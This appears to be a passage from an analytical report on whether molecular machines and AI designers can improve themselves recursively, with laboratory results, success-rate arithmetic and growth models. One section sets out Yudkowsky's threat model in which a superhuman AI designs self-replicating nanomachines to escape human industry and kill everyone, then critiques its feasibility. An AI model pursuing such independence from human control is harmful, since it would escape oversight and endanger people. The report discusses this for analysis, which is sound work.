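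Nanotechnology still appears in Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, but near the end, as something the AI designs. In 1986 Drexler had expected assemblers to build the computers that would complete his loop. Yudkowsky's loop can begin with software and ordinary chips, so Smalley's objections to the first assembler would no longer prevent it from starting. Yudkowsky left open the size of *k*, the loop's gain. Fermi had calculated that his pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium, but Yudkowsky did not think anyone understood intelligence well enough to make a similar calculation.

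## 2009 to 2026: what laboratory machines can build

Nobody has measured the gain *k* for a line of nanomachines either. But chemists have been making molecular machines for years, and we can apply the same test to each by asking whether it built another machine and whether that machine was better than its maker.

One early experiment did better on this test than most later ones. In 2009 Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce, of the Scripps Research Institute, reported a pair of RNA enzymes, strands of RNA that speed up a chemical reaction. Each enzyme made the other by joining two shorter pieces of RNA, so the pair needed only four kinds of piece. As long as the researchers kept supplying these pieces, the enzymes doubled about once an hour. Lincoln and Joyce then let a dozen pairs compete. Enzymes sometimes joined pieces that belonged to different pairs, and a few of these unplanned combinations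 multiplied so well that they took over the population.

The winners were better than the enzymes that had made them, but only at multiplying in those conditions. They were new arrangements of pieces the researchers had prepared, so the experiment could produce only combinations of those pieces.

### Machines that make molecules

The British chemist David Leigh and his group have built molecular machines that make other molecules. Their 2013 machine is a molecular ring threaded on an axle, with amino acids attached along the axle in a chosen order. The ring can't get past an amino acid without removing it, so it picks up each one in turn and adds it to a growing chain. The order on the axle therefore sets the order in the product, much as the sequence of an RNA strand does in a ribosome. About 10¹⁸ of these machines, working in parallel, made milligrams of the chain. But each ring strips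 the axle as it moves and then slides off the end, so each machine can make only one short chain.

The group's next well-known machine, described in *Stereodivergent synthesis with a programmable molecular machine* (Kassem, Lee and Leigh, 2017), has an arm that holds a molecule and swings it between two sites. A reaction at one site gives the molecule a left-handed shape, and the same reaction at the other gives it a right-handed one. The machine carries out two reactions in a row, each at either site, so it can make four products, which contain the same atoms joined in the same order but differ in shape. The chemist chooses among them by adding chemicals that move the arm.

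According to the University of Manchester's *Scientists create world's first 'molecular robot' capable of building molecules* (2017), this machine has about 150 atoms, and a billion billion of them would take up no more room than a few grains of salt. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as a robot, since the group's ring had built chains of amino acids four years earlier.

The arm is a programmable nanomachine, but its program consists of only two choices, each between two sites, which amount to two bits of information. Listing which of four elements each of the arm's own 150 atoms belongs to would take up to 300 bits, and describing how the atoms connect would take more. Every machine in the flask also receives the same chemicals at the same time, so they all make the same product. Von Neumann's constructor could build something as complicated as itself because its instructions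 could be as long as necessary, but Leigh's arm cannot take in instructions long enough to do the same.

In 2018 the group came closer to a machine that makes machines. A ring travelling along a longer track built a chain of amino acids that folded into a helix, and the helix worked as a catalyst for another reaction. The molecular machine had made a working tool, but the helix can't make rings or tracks, so it couldn't build another machine.

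When Leigh announced the arm in 2017, he expected molecular robots to begin building molecules and materials on assembly lines within 10 to 20 years, or between 2027 and 2037, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

### DNA structures that copy themselves

DNA has been a more promising material for copying. Two strands stick together if their sequences match, so chemists can decide which parts of a structure will join by choosing the sequences. In a method called DNA origami, they can fold a strand of about 7,000 bases into a tile or a more complicated shape, using a couple of hundred short strands to pin it in place.

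In 2011 the chemist Nadrian Seeman, the physicist Paul Chaikin and their colleagues at New York University copied a row of seven small DNA tiles. Loose tiles lined up against the matching tiles in the row and joined to their neighbours. When the researchers warmed the mixture, the new row separated from the first. It was a complement of the first row, like a photographic negative, so copying it reproduced the original pattern.

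Six years later the group did the same with pairs of origami tiles. In each cycle, ultraviolet light welded the new tiles together and heat separated them from the old ones. After 24 cycles there were more than 7 million copies for every original pair, compared with the 16.8 million that perfect doubling would have given. The number grew by a factor of about 1.93 per cycle. The researchers also grew two versions together whose copying speeds depended on acidity, and either could outgrow the other under the right conditions. However, the researchers had designed both versions themselves, and a pair of tiles is more like a mould than a machine, since it has no moving parts and only holds other tiles in the right order.

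The group's next structure, a DNA robot described in 2023, did have moving parts. The robot is about 100 nanometres across. It grips separate pieces, folds to bring them into position, holds them while ultraviolet light welds them together, then lets go and returns to its original shape. It used these movements to build a twisted three-dimensional object, and could also build copies of itself that worked the same way.

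This passes only the first half of the test. A molecular machine built another molecular machine, but the copy was at best as good as the original. The robot also does only a small part of the work of making a robot. People order the DNA strands, fold them into finished parts, and run the cycles of heat and light. This is roughly the second phase on the NASA team's four-phase scale. In the third, the robot would have to make its own parts.

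The computer simulation in *Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) gives some idea of what would have to be added. It divides self-copying among six kinds of small machine, all made from five kinds of block. Two kinds of machine copy the instructions. The other four sort the incoming blocks, attach them to carriers, match the carriers to the instructions, and assemble the blocks in the order the instructions give. The DNA robot does something like the last job, and the researchers do the others.

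Lano gives the system an unlimited supply of blocks, leaves out gravity and the liquid's viscosity, and does not let anything rotate. Blocks glued together never come apart, however hard a machine pushes. This last assumption makes the simulation much easier than real chemistry, where a machine that hands over atoms has to break the bond to its own tool at the right moment without breaking any others.

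### Placing carbon two atoms at a time

In 2025 and 2026, the experiments closest to Drexler's idea of an assembler used microscopes. The most important is the May 2026 work by Cowie and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, which placed carbon on silicon mechanically and then built on that carbon. Freitas and Merkle, who had been designing assemblers on paper since the last century, are co-authors. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company funded the work.

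An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and measures the tiny current between them. The tip's last few atoms are hard to control and often change, which is a problem for exact chemistry. The CBN team reversed the arrangement by moving a silicon chip with a flat, crystalline end over tall molecules that stand on a surface and serve as the sharp points. The team can use each molecule to image the chip, and the molecule can also react with it. Chemists make these molecules in bulk with identical structures, so if one is damaged or used up, the team can move the chip to another.

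The team calls them molecular tools. Each has a small cage of carbon atoms arranged as in diamond, but with one germanium atom among them. Three legs attach the cage to the surface. A pair of carbon atoms sticks up from the germanium, with an iodine atom on top to stop the pair reacting too early. Only some of the molecules land upright on their legs, and the team recognises these because they look tallest.

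Everything happens at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Hydrogen atoms cover the end of the chip and keep it from reacting, so the team first has to prepare a place for the carbon:

1. Pulses of voltage knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip, one on each side of a shallow trough in the silicon. Two silicon atoms now have a spare bond each.
2. The team moves the tool away from this site and raises the voltage until the iodine comes off. The carbon pair is now highly reactive.
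3. The team lines up the tool with the middle of the two spare bonds and sets the voltage to zero. From here on, only mechanical movement drives the reaction.
4. The microscope brings the chip and the tool together and pulls them apart again, going 50 picometres closer each time, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair. It takes a picture after each attempt and stops when the picture changes.
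5. The team moves the chip over a fresh tool and takes a close-up of the result.

In the fourth step, the upper carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms, so the carbon pair briefly joins the tool to the chip. If the bond between carbon and germanium breaks first as the tool and chip separate, the pair stays on the chip. According to the team's simulations, it briefly stands upright, then tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom, forming a bridge across the trough.

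Calculations on small stand-in molecules put the carbon–germanium and carbon–silicon bonds within about 1 percent of each other in strength, with the carbon–germanium bond slightly stronger, which suggested that the tool could easily have failed. In the laboratory, the carbon–germanium bond is nearly always the one that breaks. A more complete simulation predicted this correctly, but someone relying on the simpler calculation might have rejected a tool that works very well. Design-ahead would involve many comparisons this close, with no experiment to settle them.

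The prepared site matters as much as the tool. Carbon pairs that the team transferred to bare silicon ended up in many arrangements, whereas the two spare bonds at a prepared site guide them into one. This result partly supports both sides in the dispute over whether position alone can steer a reaction.

The team repeated the sequence with a new tool each time, placing nine carbon pairs, 18 atoms in all, in an X. The pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 degrees. The team identified them from microscope images, which closely match simulated images of the expected structure and don't match the alternatives considered.

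The other main result is smaller but matters more for building machines. The team lined up a fresh tool with a carbon pair already on the chip and added a second pair, making a four-carbon chain. Nobody had reported this structure before. The result shows that the product of one mechanical step can be the starting point for the next, which is necessary for any process that builds a solid object this way.

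### What a 93 percent success rate allows

The team's longest sequence with full statistics has four transfers and ends with two four-atom chains side by side. They tried each transfer many times.

| Transfer | What it makes | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One carbon pair on silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Second | Another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Third | A four-atom chain beside a pair | 45 of 49 | 92% |
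| Fourth | Two four-atom chains | 27 of 32 | 84% |

These rates are high for such delicate work. The chance of getting all four right in a row is

0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 = 0.70

or about 70 percent. The fourth rate is the least certain because it comes from only 32 attempts. Cowie and colleagues give a range of 68 to 93 percent for it, which would put the whole sequence somewhere between 57 and 78 percent.

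The lower rate for the fourth transfer could be chance, but it may have a chemical cause. The same wrong product appeared more than once in these attempts, and both of the team's explanations involve the neighbouring finished chain, which is close enough to take part in the reaction. Almost every new atom inside a solid machine part would have neighbours that close.

If one failure spoils the product, the chance of success falls quickly as steps are added. At 93 percent per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or about 0.07 percent, which is one in 1,400. One arm of Drexler's 1986 replicator has about a million atoms, so building it two atoms at a time would take 500,000 transfers.

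| Success rate per transfer | 100 transfers | 10,000 transfers | 500,000 transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.07% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 90% | 0.7% |
| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99% | 61% |

The team could fail only about once in 720,000 transfers to have an even chance of building a perfect arm. It failed in 24 of 351 transfers, or about one in 15, so its failure rate would have to fall by a factor of nearly 50,000.

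That comparison assumes nobody can repair a mistake. The microscope takes a picture after every attempt, so the team knows at once when something has gone wrong. If they could always put the site back as it was and try again, 100 successful transfers would take about 108 attempts, and an arm of a million atoms would take about 538,000 attempts instead of 500,000. The ability to repair mistakes would therefore help far more than any likely improvement in the success rate.

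A repair already exists for some mistakes. In nine of the 24 failures, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the chip instead of leaving its carbon there. Taleana Huff, one of the co-authors, had shown with other colleagues in 2017 how to put a single hydrogen atom back onto silicon. Misplaced carbon would probably be much harder to correct, because the strong bonds that make the finished patterns so stable would also hold it there.

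Even with perfect repair, the work would be slow. If each transfer took ten minutes (an illustrative figure), building an arm of a million atoms would take nine and a half years. At the speed Drexler assumed in 1986, it would take one second. Building the arm would also use up half a million molecular tools, because each tool supplies only one pair of carbon atoms.

### AI at the controls

Much of the time in this kind of work is spent watching and adjusting the microscope, which software can learn to do. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system trained at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee to push carbon monoxide molecules around on copper, at about 10 degrees above absolute zero.

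The system takes a picture, and an image-recognition model finds the molecules in it. Another program assigns molecules to targets, keeping the distances short. A learning program then sets the voltage, the current and the speed of the tip, and the tip drags the molecule towards its target. After each move the system takes a new picture and gives the learning program a score, with up to 10 points for getting closer and 100 for arriving. The researchers also had the tip follow the rows of copper atoms where it could, because the molecules slide more easily in those directions.

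The largest structure contains 37 molecules, about 1.5 nanometres apart, in a patch roughly 10 nanometres across. The molecules repel electrons on the copper surface, pushing them into a honeycomb pattern like the one in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Measurements confirmed that the electrons behaved as they do in graphene. The structure does something useful, but it has no moving parts and can't build anything.

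Arranging carbon monoxide molecules on copper took about 900 moves over 25 hours, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), which reprints the US Department of Energy's announcement. That is an average of 24 moves and 40 minutes per molecule. At that pace, arranging 500,000 molecules, or a million atoms, would take about 39 years, and the molecules would still only rest on the copper without being bonded to one another.

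The process was semi-automated. The announcement uses that term further down, but it starts by saying that the system worked for more than 25 hours "without a human operator". Narasimha and colleagues report that the tip sometimes changed shape during construction and began to push molecules the wrong way. A person then had to recondition it before the system could continue. The researchers had also built one section by hand first, to calibrate the distances.

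In a trial on a smaller structure, the learning program's scores rose with practice over about 120 moves. But when the researchers fitted a new tip for the 37-molecule lattice, they had to retrain the program with extra data. The system got better at using its tool, but nothing it built was used to improve the tool itself.

Automation did not make the structures much bigger either. *Precise atom manipulation through deep reinforcement learning* (2022) describes an earlier learning system that built a lattice of 42 atoms by itself. In 1989, IBM researchers had spelled their company's name with 35 atoms by hand. That took many hours, if not days, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Researchers ‘reprogram’ materials by quickly rearranging their atoms*. So far, AI has saved operators more effort than time. Bigger patterns are possible, since a Dutch group stored a kilobyte of data in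 the positions of single missing atoms in 2016.

Freitas attributed the slowness of assembly with such microscopes to the size of their moving parts. At Oak Ridge, size is probably not the main cause. The tip moves at 0.5 to 5 nanometres a second, so a 5-nanometre move takes one to ten seconds, but each move takes about a minute in total. Much of the extra time is spent taking pictures. A smaller arm would have the same problem if it still had to stop for imaging after every move.

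In another 2026 experiment, researchers from MIT and Oak Ridge used an electron beam to push columns of chromium atoms to new positions inside a crystal at room temperature. Their software saves a lot of time by finding each target with very few electrons instead of taking a full picture. It made more than 40,000 changes in about 40 minutes, roughly 40,000 times as many per minute as the 37-molecule system. But the beam can only rearrange atoms already in the crystal, so it can't add the new material that a machine part would need.

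### What would count as a first generation

None of these systems has built a better machine for a general purpose, and all of them depend heavily on people and equipment.

| System | What it still needs from outside | Did a molecular machine build a machine? | Was the product better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA enzymes, 2009 | Ready-made pieces of RNA | Yes | Yes, but only at multiplying |
| Leigh's arm, 2017 | The machines, starting molecules, a chemical signal for each step | No | – |
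| Leigh's ring, 2018 | The rings, loaded tracks, other chemicals | It built a catalyst | No, the catalyst does a different job |
| DNA robot, 2023 | Folded parts, heat, ultraviolet light, designs | Yes | No |
| CBN's microscope, 2026 | The microscope, the chip, molecular tools, designs, operators | No | – |
| Oak Ridge's microscope | The microscope and its tip, carbon monoxide, designs, an operator for repairs | No | – |

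No laboratory machine has yet built a tool that does the machine's job better than the machine itself. An assembler arm could be such a tool, but it is still very far off. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes a proposed arm with roughly 100 moving parts, while the largest mechanically built carbon pattern has 18 atoms and no moving parts.

A much smaller object could meet the requirement. If the CBN team used their present tools to build a new tool on the end of the chip, which is the part that moves, the new tool could work on the surface below. It would not need joints or motors, because the microscope would supply the motion. It would strictly be a tool, not a machine, and people would still design it. Maudslay's screws were similar, since each good screw went into a lathe that people had designed and that something else turned.

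Suppose also that the new tool needed 25 transfers. If each transfer succeeded 93 percent of the time, about one attempt in six would succeed without any repairs, which a laboratory could manage. The chemistry is a harder problem, because the present tools contain carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, germanium and iodine, but the team has shown only how to add carbon, and only in pairs that form short chains. A stiff tool needs carbon atoms that bond to three or four neighbours, as they do in the cage of the present one. The team would first have to learn to make a chain branch and to cap the leftover bonds.

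If the new tool placed carbon correctly 99 percent of the time instead of 93, the chance of finishing a 100-step structure would rise from 0.07 percent to 37 percent. The team could use the new tool to build a third, more complicated than anything the first could have finished. They could then compare the improvement from the second tool to the third with the improvement from the first to the second, which would give the first measured value of *k* for mechanosynthesis.

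## 2013 to 2026: AI as the designer of the next generation

Even if the CBN team built a series of ever better tools, people would still have to design each one. In 1986 Drexler expected software to take over this work once assemblers had built much faster computers. Instead, AI running on ordinary chips began to design working proteins. Writers on nanotechnology and on AI came to expect the improvement to come from the AI designer, with nanomachines as its products.

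### What Drexler kept and what he dropped

Drexler returned to the subject for general readers in *Radical Abundance* (2013). By then "nanotechnology" mostly meant research on fine particles and materials, so he called his proposal atomically precise manufacturing. *Book Review* (2018) compares the new book with his earlier ones and finds that assembly lines have replaced the self-copying assemblers of 1986. The reviewer had hoped for an account of what was wrong with the old idea, but Drexler never mentions that his first book had spread it.

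| Idea in 1986 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Soft machines build harder ones | Kept, with more stages in between |
| Free-standing assemblers copy themselves | Dropped in favour of factories that make parts for factories |
| A protein machine holds molecules and puts them in place | Dropped for the first generation, in which molecules drift into place |
| A finished system copies itself in about 1,000 seconds | Kept |
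| Assemblers build the computers that do the design work | Reversed by 2024, with AI on ordinary chips designing the molecular machines |

Drexler also still expected "an accelerating upward spiral of capabilities", in a passage quoted in *My Critique Of Drexler*. He thought that the change could happen at the speed of digital media, because designs would travel as files. Hanson answered that novels, music and software already travel as files and do not improve rapidly as a result. This is a good answer, since copying a design quickly does not improve it, just as copying a machine quickly does not improve the machine.

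Drexler described the first generation in more detail in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015). It would be a kind of 3D printer made of biological molecules, which would assemble itself in a liquid. Light signals from outside would control motors that move its head in steps of about a nanometre. The head would remove a protective cap from a chosen spot on the workpiece, and a building block drifting past would bond there. The printer would be too floppy to hold a small molecule exactly in place, but this method would not require it to. Later machines would position the blocks mechanically and let random motion turn them to the right angle, and even later ones would work without the liquid.

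Nobody has built the printer, but this proposal answers Smalley better than Drexler did in 2003. Smalley had treated wet and dry chemistry as a choice between two machines, whereas this proposal removes the liquid gradually.

The copying time of 1,000 seconds now applied to a factory about a metre across. If molecules one nanometre apart move past a working site at 10 centimetres a second, the site can carry out 100 million reactions a second. Drexler reduced this to one million to allow for the rest of the machinery. He also assumed enough energy and cooling, which is a large assumption. At the energy use Phoenix allowed in 2003, even a 9-kilogram factory would draw about 4.5 megawatts while copying itself in 1,000 seconds.

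In the 2015 conversation, Drexler said that soft machines are difficult to design but fairly easy to make, because chemists can already produce the molecules and let them assemble themselves. Hard machines have simple designs, but nobody can make them yet. This difference matters a great deal for what AI can contribute.

By 2024 Drexler thought AI had removed the first difficulty. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he credits AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, and newer programs that generate proteins from scratch. He still expected long development after the first protein systems, with several more generations of materials and devices. "Design will again be the bottleneck, and AI will ..." he wrote. That fits the soft machines, but by his own account the difficulty with the hard ones is making them rather than designing them.

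He had also stopped treating nanotechnology as the central development, and told readers they could largely set it aside because AI would bring similar consequences through ordinary robotics and automated research. But he hadn't abandoned it. *Drexler's Nanotech Software* describes his launch, in autumn 2024, of MSEP.one, a free program for designing molecular machinery. He hoped volunteers would build a library of parts that someone could eventually use to design a whole nanofactory. This is design-ahead again, and it has the same weakness as before, because even a complete library of designs would not give anyone a way to build the first part.

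### Yudkowsky's superhuman designer

In June 2022 Yudkowsky gave the designer a much larger role in *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. One is that such an AI would soon stop depending on human industry. In his example, a superhuman AI designs proteins that form a first set of machines, which build a second set from tougher materials. The second set can multiply without human help. He meant this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do, and he chose nanotechnology because people had already analysed its physical possibilities in some detail.

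The machines come in the same order as in Drexler's 1981 paper. Drexler's engineers would learn from each generation how to build the next, but Yudkowsky's AI works out both generations more or less in advance. The machines do the building, and nearly all of the progress comes from the AI's ability to calculate what will work.

Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict how a protein folds. Yudkowsky remarked that he heard this less often after AlphaFold 2 (2020). He is right that the objection failed, but AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures, which biologists had spent half a century working out by experiment. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable dataset. The success rates that Cowie and colleagues published in 2026 come from 351 attempts, all with one kind of tool on one kind of surface.

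In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that training an AI on a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be impractical, so it would have to apply abilities learned elsewhere. His example therefore requires calculation to replace most of the experiments, and his critics focused on this requirement.

### The 2023 critique and the laboratory record

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 essay by a computational physicist, takes its title from Yudkowsky's name for the second set of machines. "Diamondoid" refers to stiff, cage-like carbon molecules, and more loosely to any material as stiff as diamond. The physicist went through the publications of Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration to find out how far anyone had got towards building with such materials. The publications all seemed to be theoretical.

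The collaboration had one experimental partner, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham. He said that his group had spent ten months on diamond, starting in 2008, and had obtained only a few blurred images. Part of the trouble was repairing the microscope's tip. On silicon, an operator can restore a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface or applying a pulse of voltage. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it and bring it back. The group turned to silicon, where it flipped a mechanical switch made of surface atoms.

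The theory had problems too. In one simulated design, a tool with two germanium atoms failed four times out of five to leave a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. Two such tools could also fuse if they met. Later simulations were more favourable. In one that took more than 100,000 hours of processor time, the germanium tool placed its carbon successfully at both room temperature and the temperature of liquid nitrogen, according to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*. The physicist doubted that any tool could be so reliable.

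The experiments at CBN Nano Technologies have since overtaken part of this assessment.

| Claim in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nobody had mechanically placed even a few carbon atoms on diamond | Still true |
| Placing one carbon pair on any surface had proved too hard | No longer true, since CBN's team did it on silicon in 184 of 197 attempts |
| Nobody had built even a simple three-dimensional structure with a microscope tip | Still true of solid structures, since CBN's longest product is a chain of four atoms |
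| The research was "fairly dead" | Wrong, because it had continued inside a company |
| The tool calculations were useless until imaging improved | Imaging has improved on silicon, where a related tool works |

The fourth claim was a reasonable reading of the journals, but work continued in private while the published record seemed to fade out. According to a CBN scientist's biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, he worked at Nanofactory Corporation from 2008, alongside two prominent supporters of diamondoid nanotechnology. Canadian Bank Note bought the company in 2017. Estimates of progress in this field based on publications alone may therefore be too low.

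The theory was also more useful than it had seemed. *Mechanosynthesis* connects the new experiments to more than two decades of calculations by Freitas and Merkle, who contributed ideas to the three main papers. CBN's tool resembles the simulated one but has one germanium atom instead of two. Because it works on silicon, not diamond, it can't be used to determine which of the old simulations was right.

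The physicist guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the existing pace of research, if possible at all. The 2026 results do not refute that. In CBN's demonstrations so far, the tool lines up with its target and then moves only straight in and out. Blue and colleagues leave more elaborate movements, and building blocks other than carbon pairs, to future work. The private effort took 18 years from its founding to build an X of 18 carbon atoms.

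In the comments, one of Yudkowsky's supporters objected that the pace of human research didn't matter, because the question was what a million cooperating superintelligences could do in a few years. He put the chance of some kind of very powerful nanofactory at about 50 percent and the chance of a diamondoid one at about 5 percent, and called these wild guesses. The physicist replied that experiments would slow the AIs down, because they would have to either use people in ordinary laboratories and work at a human pace, or first build an automated laboratory, which would take years. The supporter thought that people who simply followed an AI's instructions would work much faster, and that the automated laboratory might take a year or two.

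Neither of them could settle this, because nobody knows how many experiments the job needs. A smarter researcher needs fewer, since each experiment can rule out more possibilities, but it's hard to believe the number would fall to zero. CBN's two nearly equal bonds are one case where a simple calculation was not enough.

### How good are AI's protein designs?

Protein design is the best place to look for evidence, because AI systems have designed thousands of molecules that people then made and tested. Most of this work is on binders, molecules that stick to a chosen target.

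*ProteoCraft*, published in November 2026, reports some of the best results. The system designed 35 small proteins to bind to PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours hide from the immune system. All 35 could be made, and 29 bound, a success rate of 83 percent. Six bound tightly. The designs were tested without the rounds of mutation and selection that laboratories usually use to improve a weak binder. The system did less well with antibody fragments for a second target, where four out of nine worked, not counting any designs that could not be produced. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 70 percent.

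PD-L1 is a very well-studied protein, which may have helped. *Is Retrieval All You Need?* (2026) tests a method that does almost no design. It looks up a known binder in a database of protein structures and fits it to the target. On five well-studied targets, 176 of 256 results (69 percent) passed the usual computer checks. The method would fail on a target with no close relative in the database, and the parts of a new kind of molecular machine would often have none. A high score on a familiar target is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on unfamiliar ones.

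The design step has become much faster. *ODesign* (2025) compares several programs by how many designs pass the computer checks in one day on a single processor, averaged over eleven targets. ODesign produced 2,672, or one every 32 seconds. An older program, BindCraft, produced 22, or about one an hour. The checks only predict whether a design will work, and some that pass would fail in a test tube.

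*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes AI agents that used laboratory results to design aptamers, which are short strands of DNA or RNA that fold up and stick to a target. Aptamers are simpler than proteins. The agents designed a batch, received the laboratory's results and designed the next batch, for three rounds.

| Round | Worked on myoglobin | Worked on thrombin |
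|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 196 (10%) | 0 of 167 (0%) |
| 2 | 9 of 244 (4%) | 54 of 208 (26%) |
| 3 | 184 of 549 (34%) | 131 of 311 (42%) |

Every thrombin design failed in the first round because the working part of each strand stuck to the short sequences that the laboratory attaches for copying. The drop in the second myoglobin round came from a stricter test, which excluded strands that stuck to almost anything. In both cases the agents learned something from the experiment that they had not allowed for in the design, and the next round was much better.

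This is a real loop of improvement, but the molecules don't run it. The AI used the results from round 2 to design the aptamers of round 3, and the round 2 aptamers themselves did not help to make them. The loop therefore still fails the test from the last section, which was whether one molecular machine built a better one.

Unlike a binder, which only has to stick to something, a machine has to move or carry out a reaction, and AI has made some progress there too. In 2025 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported enzymes designed with the help of AI that split a common type of chemical bond. *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), a newsletter on molecular nanotechnology, names the university's Institute for Protein Design as the leading source of designed protein nanomachines. Drexler's printer would need many such parts working together, and no one has yet designed a protein machine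 that builds other machines.

### If design took no time at all

Suppose a generation takes six weeks, three to design the molecules and three to make and test them in the laboratory. If AI reduces the design time to zero, a generation still takes three weeks, so the pace only doubles.

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If design takes up a fraction *d* of the cycle and becomes *s* times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

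1 / ((1 − *d*) + *d*/*s*)

| Share of the cycle spent on design | Design 10 times faster | Instant design |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

According to Drexler's account of soft and hard machines, protein work started near the bottom of this table and mechanosynthesis is near the top. AI could therefore speed up the first generation much more than the second, unless it also speeds up the experiments, which the Oak Ridge system has hardly begun to do.

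The speed-up also happens only once. In this report's first model, *r* is 0.5 for the generation in which design becomes instant. After that, every generation takes three weeks, and *r* goes back to 1. The waits will keep shrinking only if the experiments keep getting shorter.

AI can save much more time by reducing the number of rounds. Suppose a project used to need eight six-week rounds, or 48 weeks.

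| What AI changes | Rounds | Weeks per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 6 | 48 weeks |
| Design becomes instant | 8 | 3 | 24 weeks |
| Design becomes instant and more accurate | 3 | 3 | 9 weeks |
| Every design works the first time | 1 | 3 | 3 weeks |

The last row is roughly what Yudkowsky's example requires. AI has nearly reached that level for a single binder to a familiar target. At ProteoCraft's 83 percent success rate, a laboratory that tested three designs at once would have a 99.5 percent chance of at least one success. Aptamers took two or three rounds to produce good results. Nobody has tried to reach that level for a machine with dozens of new parts that have to work together.

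Design software with a higher success rate mostly saves money. For a 99 percent chance of at least one success, a laboratory would need to test 44 designs at a 10 percent success rate, but only three at 83 percent. It can test 44 designs side by side in about the same number of weeks as three, so the better software saves time only when a failure would have forced the laboratory to start another round.

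### Robots first, nanomachines last

All of this concerns one laboratory's work on small molecules. A group of writers on AI has applied the same reasoning to all of industry, with nanomachines as the last stage.

*The industrial explosion*, which the Oxford research organisation Forethought published in 2025, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. In the third, nanotechnology takes over production.

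| Stage | Estimated doubling time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Robot factories | About a year at first | Present physical technology, with AI doing all the thinking and robots all the manual work |
| Nanotechnology | Eventually days or weeks | Costs keep falling with experience, and machines can approach the growth rates of living things |

In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of about a week and the limits that natural resources would set. They also consider whether the argument for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. A good reason to think it is stronger is that robots that build robots increase output even if no robot is better than the last, whereas a second copy of a program doesn't make the program better.

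A rough check against solar panels suggests that a one-year doubling time for the first robot factories is about right for energy, if a little optimistic. A panel takes about a year to generate the energy that went into making it. If the machines that use the power take as much energy to make as the panels do, the whole system needs about two years of its own output to double. Thinner panels with less glass would shorten that. A year is harder to believe for the slowest parts of the supply chain. Robots need chips, and a leading chip factory takes between one and a half and three years or more to build. As in NASA's lunar factory, a small gap in what the system can make for itself would hold back everything else.

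The step from a year to a week depends on experience curves. In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. For solar panels, the drop has been about 20 percent. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before, endless doublings would take five years in total. This is the first model in this report with *r* = 0.8. The nineteenth doubling would be the first to take less than a week, and it would begin after 4.9 years.

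But by then the system would have grown 262,144-fold. People now use about 20 terawatts of energy, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If robot industry started at the size of the present world economy and needed as much energy per unit of output as that economy does, it would use up all of that sunlight during its thirteenth doubling, which would take about 25 days. The doubling time could fall to a week only if the industry started much smaller, used energy far more efficiently or moved into space. Weekly doubling may be possible, but on these figures it would begin very close to the energy limit and could not last long.

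The experience curve is uncertain here because it measures how fast people learned as they made more of something, and nobody has data on industries that run without people. AI might learn more from each doubling of cumulative output, or the easy improvements might already be gone.

One reader of *The industrial explosion* argued that Forethought had left out a stage. A population of fruit flies can double its total weight every one to three days without a worldwide supply chain, and metamorphosis already turns one kind of body into another. The reader suggested that engineered animals could multiply in a fly-like form and then merge into larger working bodies, and that this would be easier to develop than nanotechnology. The merging is pure speculation, and flies double that fast only when something else has grown their food. But the suggestion does start from something that already exists,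 and Jones made the same argument for soft machines.

Davidson and MacAskill also ask whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, much as Hanson and Yudkowsky had asked in 2008 about a single group. If a country with a fifth of the world's industry doubled its output every year while everyone else grew by 3 percent, it would overtake the rest combined in a little over two years. If it doubled its output every week, it would take about two weeks. If doubling took a year, rivals would have time to notice the robot factories and build their own, provided they could get the AI to run them.
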